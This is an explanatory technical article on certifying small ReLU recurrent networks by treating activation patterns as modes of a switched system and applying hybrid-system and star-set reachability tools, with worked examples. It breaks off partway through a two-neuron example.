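# Certifying small ReLU recurrent networks with hybrid-system reachability methods

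## What is a ReLU recurrent network, and why is it a switched system?

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state is the network's only memory of earlier elements. In a ReLU recurrent network, every entry of the hidden state is the output of a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

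The graph of that function has two straight pieces, so the network follows one linear rule (plus a constant) until some unit's input crosses zero, then switches to another. Control engineers call such systems piecewise-affine or switched systems, and have spent decades developing methods to analyse them. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of a system for all its inputs, now apply such methods to recurrent networks.

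They work mostly with small networks, which have several uses. In control engineering, *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a machine with one recurrent network and controls it with another, joining the two in a loop. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) studies agents that see only part of their surroundings and need a memory of past observations to choose an action. Scientists also fit recurrent networks to measured time series and then study the network in place of the system that produced the data. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) does this with electrical recordings from a cortical neuron. In AI alignment research, the Alignment Research Center (ARC)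 released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for understanding a trained network completely. The largest one its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

### The recurrence

A ReLU recurrent network updates its hidden state by

h(t+1) = ReLU(W h(t) + U x(t) + b).

Here x(t) is the input at step t, W and U are weight matrices, b is a constant bias vector, and ReLU acts on each entry separately. The hidden size d is the number of neurons, each of which corresponds to one entry of h. The sequence length T is the number of steps. The hidden state usually starts at zero, and a linear read-out y(t) = V h(t) + c turns it into an output. In a classifier, the label is the position of the largest entry of y(T). A neuron's pre-activation is the input to its ReLU. The neuron is active when this input is positive and inactive otherwise.

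The smallest example in the literature has one neuron. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, set both weights to 1 and the bias to 0, which leaves h(t+1) = max(0, h(t) + x(t)). Starting from h(0) = 0, the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 give this run:

| t | x(t) | pre-activation | h(t+1) | neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 | active |
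| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 | 2 | active |
| 2 | −1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 | active |
| 3 | −3 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0 | inactive |

For the first three steps, the network adds up its inputs. At the fourth, the sum would fall below zero, so the neuron switches off and the rule becomes "output zero". Any value of h(3) between 0 and 3 would have given the same result, so this step also erases the earlier sum.

### Activation patterns are modes

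A hybrid system mixes continuous quantities with discrete switching. Its best-known formal model is the hybrid automaton, which Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* describes as a finite graph with a set of real-valued variables. The graph's vertices are control modes, each with its own law for how the variables change, and its edges are control switches. Doyen, Frehse and colleagues add in *Verification of Hybrid Systems* that edges carry guards, which restrict when the system may jump, and resets, which change the variables when it does.

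A piecewise-affine system is a much simpler member of the family. In the discrete-time definition that De Schutter, Heemels and colleagues (2009), in *Survey of modeling, analysis, and control of hybrid systems*, give, rewritten here with h for the state and x for the input, it follows

h(t+1) = A_q h(t) + B_q x(t) + f_q whenever (h(t), x(t)) lies in C_q,

for modes q = 1, …, N. An affine rule is a linear map plus a constant. The regions C_q are convex polyhedra, sets that finitely many linear inequalities cut out, and they do not overlap except at their edges. Each single inequality describes a half-space.

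The survey's first example is an integrator with saturation, a running total s that adds each input u but cannot exceed 1, so that s(t+1) = min(1, s(t) + u(t)). It has two modes, "add" and "stay at 1". It is equivalent to the one-neuron network, because substituting s = 1 − h and u = −x turns the network's update h ← max(0, h + x) into s ← min(1, s + u).

The general case takes one line of algebra. Record which neurons are active at a step in a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. Multiplying by D does the same work as the ReLU, so

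h(t+1) = D(W h(t) + U x(t) + b) = (DW) h(t) + (DU) x(t) + Db.

With D fixed, this is an affine rule with A = DW, B = DU and f = Db. The matrix D is the activation pattern, and each pattern is a mode. A mode's region is the set of pairs (h, x) for which the pre-activations have the signs the pattern specifies. Neuron i contributes the half-space W_i h + U_i x + b_i > 0 if it is active in the pattern, and W_i h + U_i x + b_i ≤ 0 if it is not, where W_i and U_i are the i-th rows of W and U. The region is the intersection of these d half-spaces, so it is a convex polyhedron. Where two regions meet, a pre-activation is zero and both rules give the same next state, so the update is continuous. The same construction works for feedforward networks, and *REALM* (2026) uses it to divide their input space into cells with one affine map each.

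With d neurons there are at most 2^d patterns, some of which may never occur. For example, if one neuron's weights and bias are the negatives of another's, no state and input can make both active at once. Over T steps the network goes through a sequence of T patterns. There can be as many as 2^(dT) such sequences, and much of the computation in verification is due to their number.

The same structure usually appears in the scientific literature in a slightly different form. Eisenmann and colleagues write z(t) = A z(t−1) + W ReLU(z(t−1)) + h, where h is a constant vector, and replace the ReLU with a diagonal 0/1 matrix, which gives one linear map plus a constant for each 0/1 pattern. Because the ReLU acts on the old state, the region boundaries are where a coordinate of z is zero. M neurons give 2^M regions with M·2^(M−1) pieces of boundary between them (for two neurons, four quadrants and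 four half-axes), as counted by Monfared and Durstewitz (2020) in *Transformation of ReLU-based recurrent neural networks from discrete-time to continuous-time*. A ReLU recurrent network also takes this form, with A = 0 and an input term, if one tracks its pre-activations instead of its hidden state.

Some switched systems can also be rewritten as ReLU networks. In *Equivalence of hybrid dynamical models*, Heemels, De Schutter and Bemporad (2001) consider a system that multiplies its state x by 0.8 when x is non-negative and by −0.8 when x is negative, then adds an input u. They rewrite the update as −0.8x + 1.6 max(0, x) + u. This is a one-neuron network in the form Eisenmann and colleagues use, although Heemels and his coauthors were working in control theory and were not considering neural networks.

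In a ReLU recurrent network, the current state and input completely determine the mode, whereas in a general switched system the mode can also depend on time, an outside command, or past modes. De Schutter and colleagues remark that systems whose mode depends only on the present state are, strictly, not "real" hybrid systems. The network is easier to handle than a hybrid automaton because it has no resets and no separate record of its previous mode.

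The other feature, a new input at every step, makes verification harder because no equation determines that input. A proof treats the input sequence as a disturbance that may take any allowed value at each step. Each input both changes the state and helps determine the mode. In the closed loop that Zhang and Xu study, each output becomes the next input, so only the starting state is free. For a network that reads external data, a proof has to cover every allowed sequence of T inputs.

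### Reachable sets and verdicts

Verification methods deal with this freedom by following sets of states instead of single ones. Let X(t) be the set of inputs allowed at step t. The reachable set starts as R(0) = {h(0)} and grows by

R(t+1) = {ReLU(W h + U x + b) : h in R(t), x in X(t)}.

For the one-neuron network with inputs between −3 and 3, R(1) is the interval from 0 to 3, R(2) is the interval from 0 to 6, and R(t) is the interval from 0 to 3t. Larger networks have reachable sets with more complicated shapes, because a neuron can be active on part of a set and inactive on the rest. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023) distinguish three cases by the lowest value l and highest value u that a neuron's pre-activation takes over the current set. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active throughout and the set passes unchanged. If u ≤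 0, the neuron's coordinate becomes zero. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the method must split the set where the pre-activation is zero and treat each part separately. Tran and colleagues store the pieces as star sets, a notation for polyhedra. The neuron in the one-neuron example is unstable at every step, but if the inputs are restricted to the interval from 1 to 3, it becomes stable and only one mode remains.

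To avoid the cutting, many methods compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the reachable set. For example, two neurons with opposite weights that start at zero have the state h = (max(0, x), max(0, −x)) after one step. If x ranges from −1 to 1, the reachable set is two line segments, from the origin to (1, 0) and from the origin to (0, 1), and the two entries of h never sum to more than 1. The smallest box containing this set is the unit square, where the sum reaches 2 at the corner (1, 1). If every point in the box is safe, then every reachable state is safe, but a violation in the box may be spurious, meaning that no input produces it.

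A method is sound if whatever it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it answers yes or no to every query in its scope. A method can be complete for sequences of ten steps but unable to prove anything about sequences of every length. The exact algorithm of Tran and colleagues is sound and complete for a fixed number of steps, while their faster variant over-approximates and is sound but not complete. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) describes a procedure that answers either Verified or Unknown. In its worked illustration, the correct label's score is at least 0.18 and a rival's is at most 0.21. These ranges overlap, so the bounds don't prove that the correct label always scores higher, although it may well do so.

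A proof produces a certificate that others can check, such as a set of valid bounds. A refutation produces a counterexample, an input sequence that breaks the property, which can be checked by running the network once. Jacoby and colleagues ask whether the one-neuron network, with inputs between −3 and 3, can output 16 or more within five steps. It cannot, because the largest possible output is 3 · 5 = 15. If the threshold is lowered to 15, the sequence 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 is a counterexample.

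Marzari and Marchesini raise a further difficulty for controllers, which is that an agent's observations depend on its earlier actions. If the analysis lets every input vary freely within its range, the resulting set of hidden states can be exact for the network and still include states that never arise when the agent runs in its environment. A property proved for this larger set also holds for the deployed system, but a violation found in it may be one that the system could not produce.

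### Four kinds of property

Local robustness concerns a neighbourhood of one sequence x̄, which the network labels j. For a perturbation size ε it states:

for all x with ‖x(t) − x̄(t)‖ ≤ ε at every t: y_j(T) > y_i(T) for every i ≠ j.

This is the most common target, partly because it needs no description of the task. It is also the weakest evidence of competence among the four, because a network that gave every sequence the same label would be perfectly robust. Each proof covers one neighbourhood, so Tran and colleagues report the share of a collection of sequences that passes, such as 20 out of 25.

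Bounded safety says that the network stays out of an unsafe set B for T steps:

for all x with x(t) in X(t), and all t ≤ T: h(t) is not in B.

The set can also restrict the outputs, as in the question about 16. Some of these properties hold only because T is finite. For example, the one-neuron network stays below 16 for five steps but can exceed it at the sixth.

An invariant covers all time. It is a family of sets I(t), possibly the same set at every step, with

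h(0) in I(0), and for all t, all h in I(t) and all x in X: ReLU(W h + U x + b) is in I(t+1).

The second condition concerns a single update, so it can cover sequences of any length. If no I(t) touches the unsafe set, the network is always safe. For the one-neuron network, "h(t) ≤ 3t" is an invariant because it holds at the start and adding an input of at most 3 preserves it. No constant bound is an invariant for this network. If the recurrent weight is halved, so that h(t+1) = max(0, 0.5 h(t) + x(t)), the constant bound h ≤ 6 is an invariant, because 0.5 · 6 + 3 = 6.

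Correctness on a whole input domain D compares the network with a function g that defines the right answer:

for all x in D: label(x) = g(x).

We must be able to write down a mathematical definition of g. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that for an image classifier this would mean defining mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. Algorithmic tasks don't have this problem. For example, the task of several ARC networks, "Give the position of the second-largest number", can be defined exactly with linear inequalities.

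Testing can refute any of these statements, but it cannot prove them when the inputs are real-valued, because each statement covers infinitely many sequences. (Over a small finite domain, such as the 1,024 binary sequences of length ten, testing every input is a proof.) The smallest ARC network that picks the second-largest number has 10 parameters, reads two numbers and errs on roughly 1 in 13,000 random inputs. A test on 1,000 random inputs would miss the fault about 93 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of seeing an error requires about 39,000 inputs. More careful sampling gives a firmer statement, but still a statistical one. The method of Marzari and Marchesini estimates how much of the hidden-state space leads to a violation, within a margin ε and with a stated confidence, so an estimate of zero still leaves room for violations up to that margin. The modes make it possible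 to check properties without sampling. For all inputs that produce the same sequence of activation patterns, the output is a single affine function of the whole input sequence, so a linear program, a routine optimisation problem, can check a linear property for all of them at once.

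## Can existing hybrid-system tools be run on such a network directly?

General hybrid-system tools can be run directly on a ReLU recurrent network if it has only a few neurons. Engineers developed these tools for systems such as thermostats and bouncing balls, which have few modes and change continuously within each one. In a ReLU recurrent network, each mode applies a single affine map, which is easy to compute, but each added neuron can double the number of modes.

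### What the tools take as input

Hybrid-system tools take a description of the system as a hybrid automaton. *Reachability of Hybrid Systems in Space-Time* (Frehse, 2015) defines the type of automaton analysed by one algorithm in SpaceEx, a widely used tool. Each mode, called a location, has a region in which the system may stay and a differential equation ds/dt = As + u for the state s, where u may take any value in a bounded convex set. Each transition between locations has a guard and an affine reset s ← Rs + w.

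The algorithm keeps a list of pairs, each consisting of a location and a convex set of states. For each pair, it computes every state that the differential equation can reach from the set (the flowpipe), intersects the flowpipe with the guards of the outgoing transitions, and applies the resets to the intersections. It adds the results to the list as new pairs unless a set already on the list contains them. When no new pairs appear, the list has reached a fixed point and covers every state the system can reach. The algorithm may never reach a fixed point, since the problem is undecidable in general. Frehse also warns that one transition can produce several new pairs, so the list can grow explosively.

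The tools differ mainly in how they store sets and in which dynamics they allow:

- SpaceEx describes a convex set by its support function, which gives the set's extent in any chosen direction, and switches to polyhedra to intersect sets or check containment. Verimag's *SpaceEx* page lists the platform as open source and actively maintained.
- PHAVer computes with polyhedra in exact arithmetic. Its latest version dates from 2007, and Verimag's *PHAVer* page recommends a successor, PHAVerLite, which allows only constant bounds on each variable's rate of change but accepts any convex linear relation between the values before and after a jump.
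- CORA is a MATLAB toolbox that takes a list of locations with their dynamics, guards and resets. Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, in *CORA v2026 Manual*, call the intersection of reachable sets with guards the most challenging part of the analysis.
- JuliaReach, which Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues (2019) wrote in the Julia language, pairs reachability algorithms with a library that can postpone set computations until it needs the result.
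- MPT is a MATLAB toolbox for computing with polytopes (bounded polyhedra), which control engineers use for piecewise-affine systems. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, build on it in their own tool for verifying neural networks.

### A two-neuron network as an automaton

The following network keeps track of the largest input it has read so far:

h1(t+1) = ReLU(x(t) − h1(t) − h2(t))

h2(t+1) = ReLU(h1(t) + h2(t))

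Both neurons start at zero, and the output is their sum, m = h1 + h2. At each step h2 becomes the old m, and h1 becomes the amount by which the new input x exceeds the old m, or zero if it doesn't. The new sum is therefore the larger of the old m and x. The inputs 1, 3 and 2 take the state (h1, h2) to (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 3), with outputs 1, 3 and 3. The output stays at zero until a positive input arrives.

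The network has four modes:

| Active neurons | Guard | Update | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | x > h1 + h2 and h1 + h2 > 0 | h1 ← x − h1 − h2, h2 ← h1 + h2 | new maximum |
| h1 only | x > h1 + h2 and h1 + h2 ≤ 0 | h1 ← x − h1 − h2, h2 ← 0 | first positive input |
| h2 only | x ≤ h1 + h2 and h1 + h2 > 0 | h1 ← 0, h2 ← h1 + h2 | maximum unchanged |
| neither | x ≤ h1 + h2 and h1 + h2 ≤ 0 | h1 ← 0, h2 ← 0 | no positive input yet |

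The table needs two adjustments before a tool can read it. The tool is built for continuous motion between jumps, and the network has none, so the derivatives of h1 and h2 are set to zero and only the resets change them. Guards can refer only to state variables, so the current input must become a third variable, x, that gets a fresh value at every jump. This is simple in PHAVerLite's format. With inputs between −3 and 3 and primes marking values after the jump, the "new maximum" transition is the guard in the table's first row together with h1′ = x − h1 − h2, h2′ = h1 + h2 and −3 ≤ x′ ≤ 3. Frehse's resets produce a single value, so there the range of inputs must come from the differential equation. In that version, x starts at 0 and changes at any rate between −3 and 3, and a clock triggers the jump after one time unit.

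The algorithm finishes in three steps on this network. The first step reaches the line segment from the origin to (3, 0). The second fills in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the third adds no new points. The output therefore never exceeds 3, however long the sequence. Only two of the four modes remain possible after the first positive input, because h1 + h2 can't return to zero.

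### The number of modes

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) remark in *Neural Abstractions* that tools for hybrid automata target models that rarely have more than a hundred modes. A network with seven neurons already has 128 modes, one with 16 has 65,536, and one with 20 has 1,048,576. Each mode of the 16-neuron network has 16 guard inequalities, so the full description contains over a million inequalities, while the recurrent layer, with one input per step, has only 288 weights and biases. SpaceEx has computed complete fixed points for systems with more than 100 state variables, so the network's 16 are not the obstacle.

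If each mode gets its own location, 16 neurons allow up to 4^16 transitions, about 4.3 billion, because a discrete step can land in any region, whereas a continuous-time trajectory can pass only into a neighbouring one. Using a single location avoids this, but still requires a self-loop for each of the 65,536 modes.

A translator can discard activation patterns that never occur. Abate and colleagues use a linear program to test whether a pattern's region is empty. If each program took a millisecond, testing every pattern would take about a minute for 16 neurons, 17 minutes for 20 and 35 years for 40. They therefore search a tree, fixing one neuron at a time and dropping a branch as soon as its region is empty.

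The search is useful when many neurons divide a space of few dimensions. For example, twelve lines cut a plane into at most 79 pieces, far fewer than the 4,096 patterns of twelve neurons. A recurrent network has d boundaries in a space of at least d dimensions, because each neuron is also a state variable. For almost all weights, all 2^d regions are therefore non-empty if states and inputs can take any value. Modes can be ruled out only when the analysis is restricted to states the network can reach, but finding those states is the purpose of the analysis.

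CORA can avoid such lists for systems made of interacting components. In an example from Althoff and colleagues, 15 components with 10 locations each would combine into 10^15 locations, but CORA builds a combined location only when the reachable set enters it. One could try to model each neuron as a component with two locations, "active" and "inactive". However, all neurons switch at the same moment, each with its own guard, and CORA currently allows only one non-empty guard among transitions that fire together.

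### Published attempts

*Neural Abstractions* applies an existing hybrid-system tool, SpaceEx, to feedforward ReLU networks. The method trains a network to approximate the right-hand side of a nonlinear differential equation. An SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas about numbers, then proves a bound on the approximation error, so the network plus a disturbance of that size over-approximates the original system. Finally, the method translates the network into a hybrid automaton with affine dynamics and passes it to SpaceEx.

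| Model | Hidden neurons | Possible patterns | Modes found | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 10 + 16 | 67,108,864 | 8 | 215 |
| Steam governor | 12 | 4,096 | 29 | 219 |
| Exponential | 14 + 14 | 268,435,456 | 12 | 308 |
| Water tank | 12 | 4,096 | 6 | 49 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 10 | 1,024 | 12 | 19 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 12 + 10 | 4,194,304 | 32 | 59 |

SpaceEx proved all six models safe. Flow*, which works directly on the nonlinear equations, was much faster on the jet engine (1.3 seconds) and the steam governor (62 seconds), but proved nothing about the other four. Certifying the approximation took most of the time reported in the table. The experiments show that translation works for automata with up to 32 modes, all from low-dimensional systems. They provide little evidence about recurrent networks with 16 neurons, and Abate and colleagues say that large numbers of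 modes are a significant difficulty for SpaceEx.

Musau and Johnson (2018), in *Verification of Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks (Benchmark Proposal)*, tried general tools on recurrent networks. Their two benchmarks have five neurons each. One imitates a system that settles to a fixed point, and the other imitates a pendulum under an outside force. Both use the smooth tanh function, so each has a single mode and a nonlinear differential equation. Flow* and another reachability tool, C2E2, failed on both benchmarks, and the number of modes can't explain why. Musau and Johnson point to the difficulty of handling nonlinear continuous dynamics, but a discrete-time ReLU network has no continuous dynamics.

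Other toolchains verify a network that controls a physical system. *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems* (Jiang, 2023) describes Verisig, which turns a controller with sigmoid activations into a hybrid automaton. The sigmoid is smooth and solves a quadratic differential equation, so the automaton can compute a whole layer by letting time pass. A network with L layers of N neurons needs only L + 1 modes and 2N state variables, and the running time of Verisig with Flow* grew linearly with network size. The construction depends on smoothness, so it doesn't work for ReLU. For ReLU controllers, Jiang computes the network's outputs outside the automaton with a star-set analysis, then uses a flowpipe computation to follow the physical system until the next control step.

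Tran, Yang and colleagues split the analysis in a similar way for a cruise controller with five layers of 20 ReLU neurons. These 100 neurons have about 10^30 possible on/off patterns. With a linear model of the cars, NNV's over-approximate star method took 9.6 seconds to prove that the following car keeps a safe distance for 50 control steps, for one range of starting speeds.

### What specialised verifiers kept

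These verifiers push sets through affine maps and intersect them with half-spaces, as the hybrid-system tools do, but they don't list the modes in advance. NNV applies a layer's weights to the whole set and then handles the neurons one at a time, splitting the set only when a neuron is unstable.

An automaton could do the same with one jump for the affine map and then, for each neuron, a choice between "keep the value" and "set it to zero". This would take about d + 1 locations instead of 2^d. Only the number of sets could then grow exponentially, and only if the sets split. A general tool would still lose precision. Four of CORA's seven methods for guard intersection enclose the result in rotated boxes, and a recurrent network may cross a guard at every unstable neuron in every step, so the errors can build up quickly.

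The set representation also had to change. Whenever a neuron is inactive, the mode's matrix DW has a row of zeros and is singular. Frehse notes that mapping a polyhedron through a singular matrix can take exponential time if the polyhedron is stored as inequalities. Support functions make the map easy to compute but intersections hard, while star sets make both easy. Tran, Yang and colleagues tested polyhedra and exact star sets on 45 feedforward networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Their polyhedron method ran out of time on most of the networks, whereas exact star sets settled one safety property for all 45 in 1,371 seconds.

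### Which tools accept recurrent networks

In NNV's *Recurrent Neural Networks* tutorial, the user enters the matrices W and U and the bias, selects ReLU and chooses the number of steps (5 to 20 in the example). No list of modes is needed. The current position of the main tools is as follows:

| Tool | Input | Recurrent networks |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceEx, PHAVerLite | hybrid automaton | only after translation |
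| CORA v2026 | automaton or network | "mainly supports feed-forward neural networks" |
| JuliaReach | automaton or network | documented network type is feedforward |
| NNV 3.0 | network | yes, since version 2.0 (2023) |
| StarV | network | yes |
| α,β-CROWN | network | yes |

The entries for StarV and α,β-CROWN come from a comparison in NNV's *Supported Architectures & Layers*, compiled by NNV's own developers. The comparison shows no recurrent support for CORA, Marabou, nnenum, NeuralSAT or Verisig. A tool without such support can still check a recurrent network over a fixed number of steps T if the user first unrolls it into a feedforward network with T copies of the recurrent layer.

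## How does polyhedral reachability follow a set of inputs through time?

Polyhedral reachability takes the set of allowed inputs at each time step and computes every hidden state those inputs can produce. If the input sets are polyhedra, the exact set of reachable states at each step is a finite union of polyhedra. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) proved this for feedforward networks in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* by grouping the points of a set by the signs of their entries. The ReLU leaves a point unchanged if all its entries are positive and maps it to the origin if none are. With n neurons, each of the remaining 2^n − 2 sign patterns contributes one polyhedron, possibly empty. Later algorithms compute the same result without checking every pattern, because they split a set only at unstable neurons.

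### One time step

Tran and colleagues built such an algorithm for recurrent networks. Suppose that the polyhedra S_1, …, S_m together make up the reachable set R(t), and that the allowed inputs X(t) form another polyhedron. For each S_j, the algorithm does the following:

1. It applies the recurrent weights and the bias to every state, which gives the polyhedron W S_j + b.
2. It adds the contribution of the new input, U X(t), by a Minkowski sum. The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other.
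3. It applies the ReLU to neuron 1, then neuron 2, and so on up to neuron d. It keeps the set if the neuron is active throughout, projects it (sets that coordinate to zero) if the neuron is inactive throughout, and splits it at zero if the neuron is unstable, after which it projects only the negative part. To tell which case applies, it needs the range of the neuron's pre-activation over the set.

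The resulting pieces for all j make up R(t+1). Step 2 is exact because any allowed input can follow any state. If inputs depended on earlier inputs, the sum would include impossible combinations. Step 3 can process the neurons one at a time because each ReLU changes only its own coordinate. The read-out applies one more affine map, and a linear program for each piece then checks whether the outputs intersect the unsafe set.

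*Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) illustrates step 3 with the square whose corners are (±1, ±1). The first neuron is unstable, so the algorithm cuts the square along the vertical axis. The right half stays unchanged, and the left half collapses onto the segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1). If one continues the example to the second neuron, both pieces split again, giving the square with opposite corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), two of its edges, and the origin. This square contains the other three pieces, so it alone would describe the reachable set. The algorithm still carries all four pieces forward because it doesn't check for overlaps.

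Each split can double the number of pieces, so there can be up to 2^(dT) pieces after T steps, although there are usually far fewer.

### What each description of a set costs

The steps above don't depend on how a program stores a polyhedron, but their cost does. A program can store the inequalities that bound the polyhedron (the half-space form), its corners (the vertex form), or a star. A star consists of a centre c, basis vectors v_1, …, v_m, and linear constraints on the coefficients α_1, …, α_m. It represents the set

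{c + α_1 v_1 + … + α_m v_m : Cα ≤ k}.

Any bounded polyhedron can take this form, with the origin as the centre, the coordinate directions as basis vectors and the polyhedron's own inequalities as constraints.

| Operation | Half-spaces | Vertices | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine map | hard if the matrix is singular | multiply every vertex | multiply the centre and the basis vectors |
| Minkowski sum | eliminate variables | add every pair of vertices, then discard non-vertices | add the centres, join the two lists of basis vectors and constraints |
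| Cut at zero | add one inequality | find every edge that crosses zero | add one inequality |
| Range of one neuron | linear program | compare the vertices | linear program |
| Convex hull of several sets | convert to vertices and back | pool the vertices, then discard non-vertices | expensive |
| Storing a 40-dimensional box | 80 inequalities | about 1.1 trillion vertices | 40 basis vectors, 80 constraints |

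A recurrent network needs the first four operations at every step. The half-space form is poor at the first two. The vertex form handles the affine map well but has trouble with cuts, as the algorithms in Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, show. Cutting a polyhedron requires knowing which pairs of vertices are joined by an edge. Zago and his coauthors test each pair by checking whether its midpoint is also a mixture of the vertices with one of the two left out. If it is, there is no edge. Each test is a small mixed-integer feasibility problem, and a ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 vertices and therefore 523,776 pairs. Where an edge crosses zero, the algorithm computes the crossing point. For example, the edge from (−0.988, 1.453) to (1.596, 0.102) meets the vertical axis at (0, 0.936). In the version that takes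 convex hulls, the algorithm then solves another feasibility problem for every point to find which are still vertices.

For a star, both the map and the cut take a few matrix multiplications. An affine map replaces c by Wc + b and each v_i by W v_i, and leaves the constraints unchanged, even when W is singular. A cut keeps the centre and basis vectors and adds one constraint on the coefficients. If V is the matrix of basis vectors, the condition gᵀh ≤ r on the state becomes (gᵀV)α ≤ r − gᵀc. The program never has to compute an explicit description of the polyhedron in the space of hidden states.

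Stars were much faster than half-space polyhedra when Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested both methods, with 90 processor cores each, on 17 safety queries about aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Each network had six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The polyhedron method exceeded the one-hour time limit on seven queries. The star method finished all 17 queries, 16 of them in under 80 seconds, and was between 36 and 80 times faster on the ten that both methods finished. Some of its advantage over other kinds of tool comes from the hardware, since different cores can process different stars at the same time. On one query, the star method took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten, while the SMT solver Reluplex took 653 seconds.

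The linear programs for the neurons' ranges take up the largest share of the remaining computing time. Tran and colleagues avoid many of them by storing a lower and an upper bound for each coefficient, from which they quickly calculate a rough range for every neuron. If the rough range lies on one side of zero, the neuron is stable and needs no linear program. If the rough range is too wide, the algorithm may split a set needlessly, which adds an empty or flat piece but leaves the answer correct.

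Other set representations suit some networks better than stars. Zago and colleagues report that their exact vertex algorithm outperforms earlier reachability methods on the collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs, so an input box has just 32 vertices. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) describes a method that stores all of a polyhedron's faces and how they fit together. This method was also competitive on these networks, but the structure becomes complicated in high dimensions. Zhang and Xu replace the list of pieces with hybrid zonotopes, which hold the whole union in one description that grows in proportion to the number of unstable neurons met so far. Binary variables now represent the branching, and a solver has to search over their values when it checks a property.

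### How past inputs stay in the set

Stars are particularly useful for recurrent networks because of how they handle the Minkowski sum. When the algorithm adds a new input set, it appends that set's basis vectors and coefficients to those already in the star, and no later step removes them. After T steps with q input numbers each, every star has Tq coefficients, the first q for the first input, the next q for the second, and so on. Each split adds a constraint on these coefficients. A star at step T therefore describes both a set of hidden states and the exact set of input sequences that lead to them through one particular sequence of activation patterns.

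The star keeps this information after projection. When the left half of the square collapsed onto a segment, the star lost a direction in its basis matrix but kept both coefficients and the constraint α_1 ≤ 0. Many pairs of coefficients now give the same state, but they remain distinct in the star.

Unrolling achieves the same thing by building a bigger network. For t steps and n neurons, Jacoby and colleagues count (t − 1)n new nodes, which would be 763 for a seven-neuron network over 110 steps. The star algorithm reuses the same small matrices at every step and stores the history as constraints. In a network with two neurons that reads 40 numbers per step for 20 steps, each star has 800 coefficients, their bounds, and at most 40 constraints from splits in the hidden layer. The algorithm avoids constructing and encoding a large network, but in the worst case it may have to follow as many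 activation patterns as unrolling. A feedforward network with N neurons can produce 2^N stars, and N = dT gives the same 2^(dT) as before.

This record of past inputs also yields the counterexamples. To check a property, the algorithm adds the inequalities of the unsafe set to the constraints of each output star. If the constraints still have a solution, every solution is an input sequence that breaks the property. The input at step k is

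x(k) = c_k + V_k α_k,

where c_k and V_k are the centre and basis of the k-th input set and α_k is that step's block of coefficients. Every allowed sequence belongs to some star, so collecting the solutions from all the stars gives all the counterexamples and not just one. No further search is necessary. In one of the feedforward collision-avoidance networks, 60 of the 421 output stars reached the unsafe set, and the program assembled the complete set of bad inputs from them in about a second. The stars can also be reused to check another property of the same inputs.

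Tran and colleagues applied this to a small speaker-recognition network and 25 input sequences of 20 steps, allowing each input number to change by up to 0.01. They found counterexamples for 12 of the 25. For the first sequence, some perturbed inputs change the label from speaker 1 to speaker 10. RnnVerify, the tool of Jacoby and colleagues, had reported this network as robust on all 25 sequences at every length from 2 to 20. It also did so when Tran's team raised the permitted change to 1, which is hard to believe of any trained network and suggests a fault in RnnVerify or in the way Tran's team ran it. One of the two tools must be wrong, and anyone can check which by running the network on a counterexample.

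### A two-neuron network, worked in full

The following network reads two numbers, x0 and x1, and should output the position of the smaller one. It has the same shape as the ten-parameter network from ARC, with whole numbers in place of the trained weights. It has no biases, and its hidden state starts at zero.

| Weights | Neuron or logit 1 | Neuron or logit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input U | 1 | −1 |
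| Recurrent W | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Output V | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The logits are the two entries of the output, y1 and y2, and the larger one determines the answer. A correct network has y1 > y2 when x0 < x1, and y2 > y1 when x1 < x0.

Let both inputs be any real numbers. Each input set is then a star with centre 0, a single basis vector 1 and no constraints, so the coefficients are x0 and x1. The original star algorithms assumed bounded inputs, but *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions* (Antal, Ábrahám and Masara, 2025) points out that the exact algorithm works unchanged on unbounded sets. It splits a neuron whose range is −∞ to ∞ like any other unstable neuron.

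At the first step there is no earlier state, so the pre-activations are x0·(1, −1). Neuron 1 is unstable, and the algorithm splits the line at x0 = 0. On the part with x0 ≥ 0, neuron 2 receives −x0, which is never positive, so its coordinate becomes zero. On the part with x0 < 0, neuron 1's coordinate becomes zero and neuron 2 passes −x0 on. This leaves two stars:

- for x0 ≥ 0, the state is h(1) = x0·(1, 0);
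- for x0 < 0, the state is h(1) = x0·(0, −1).

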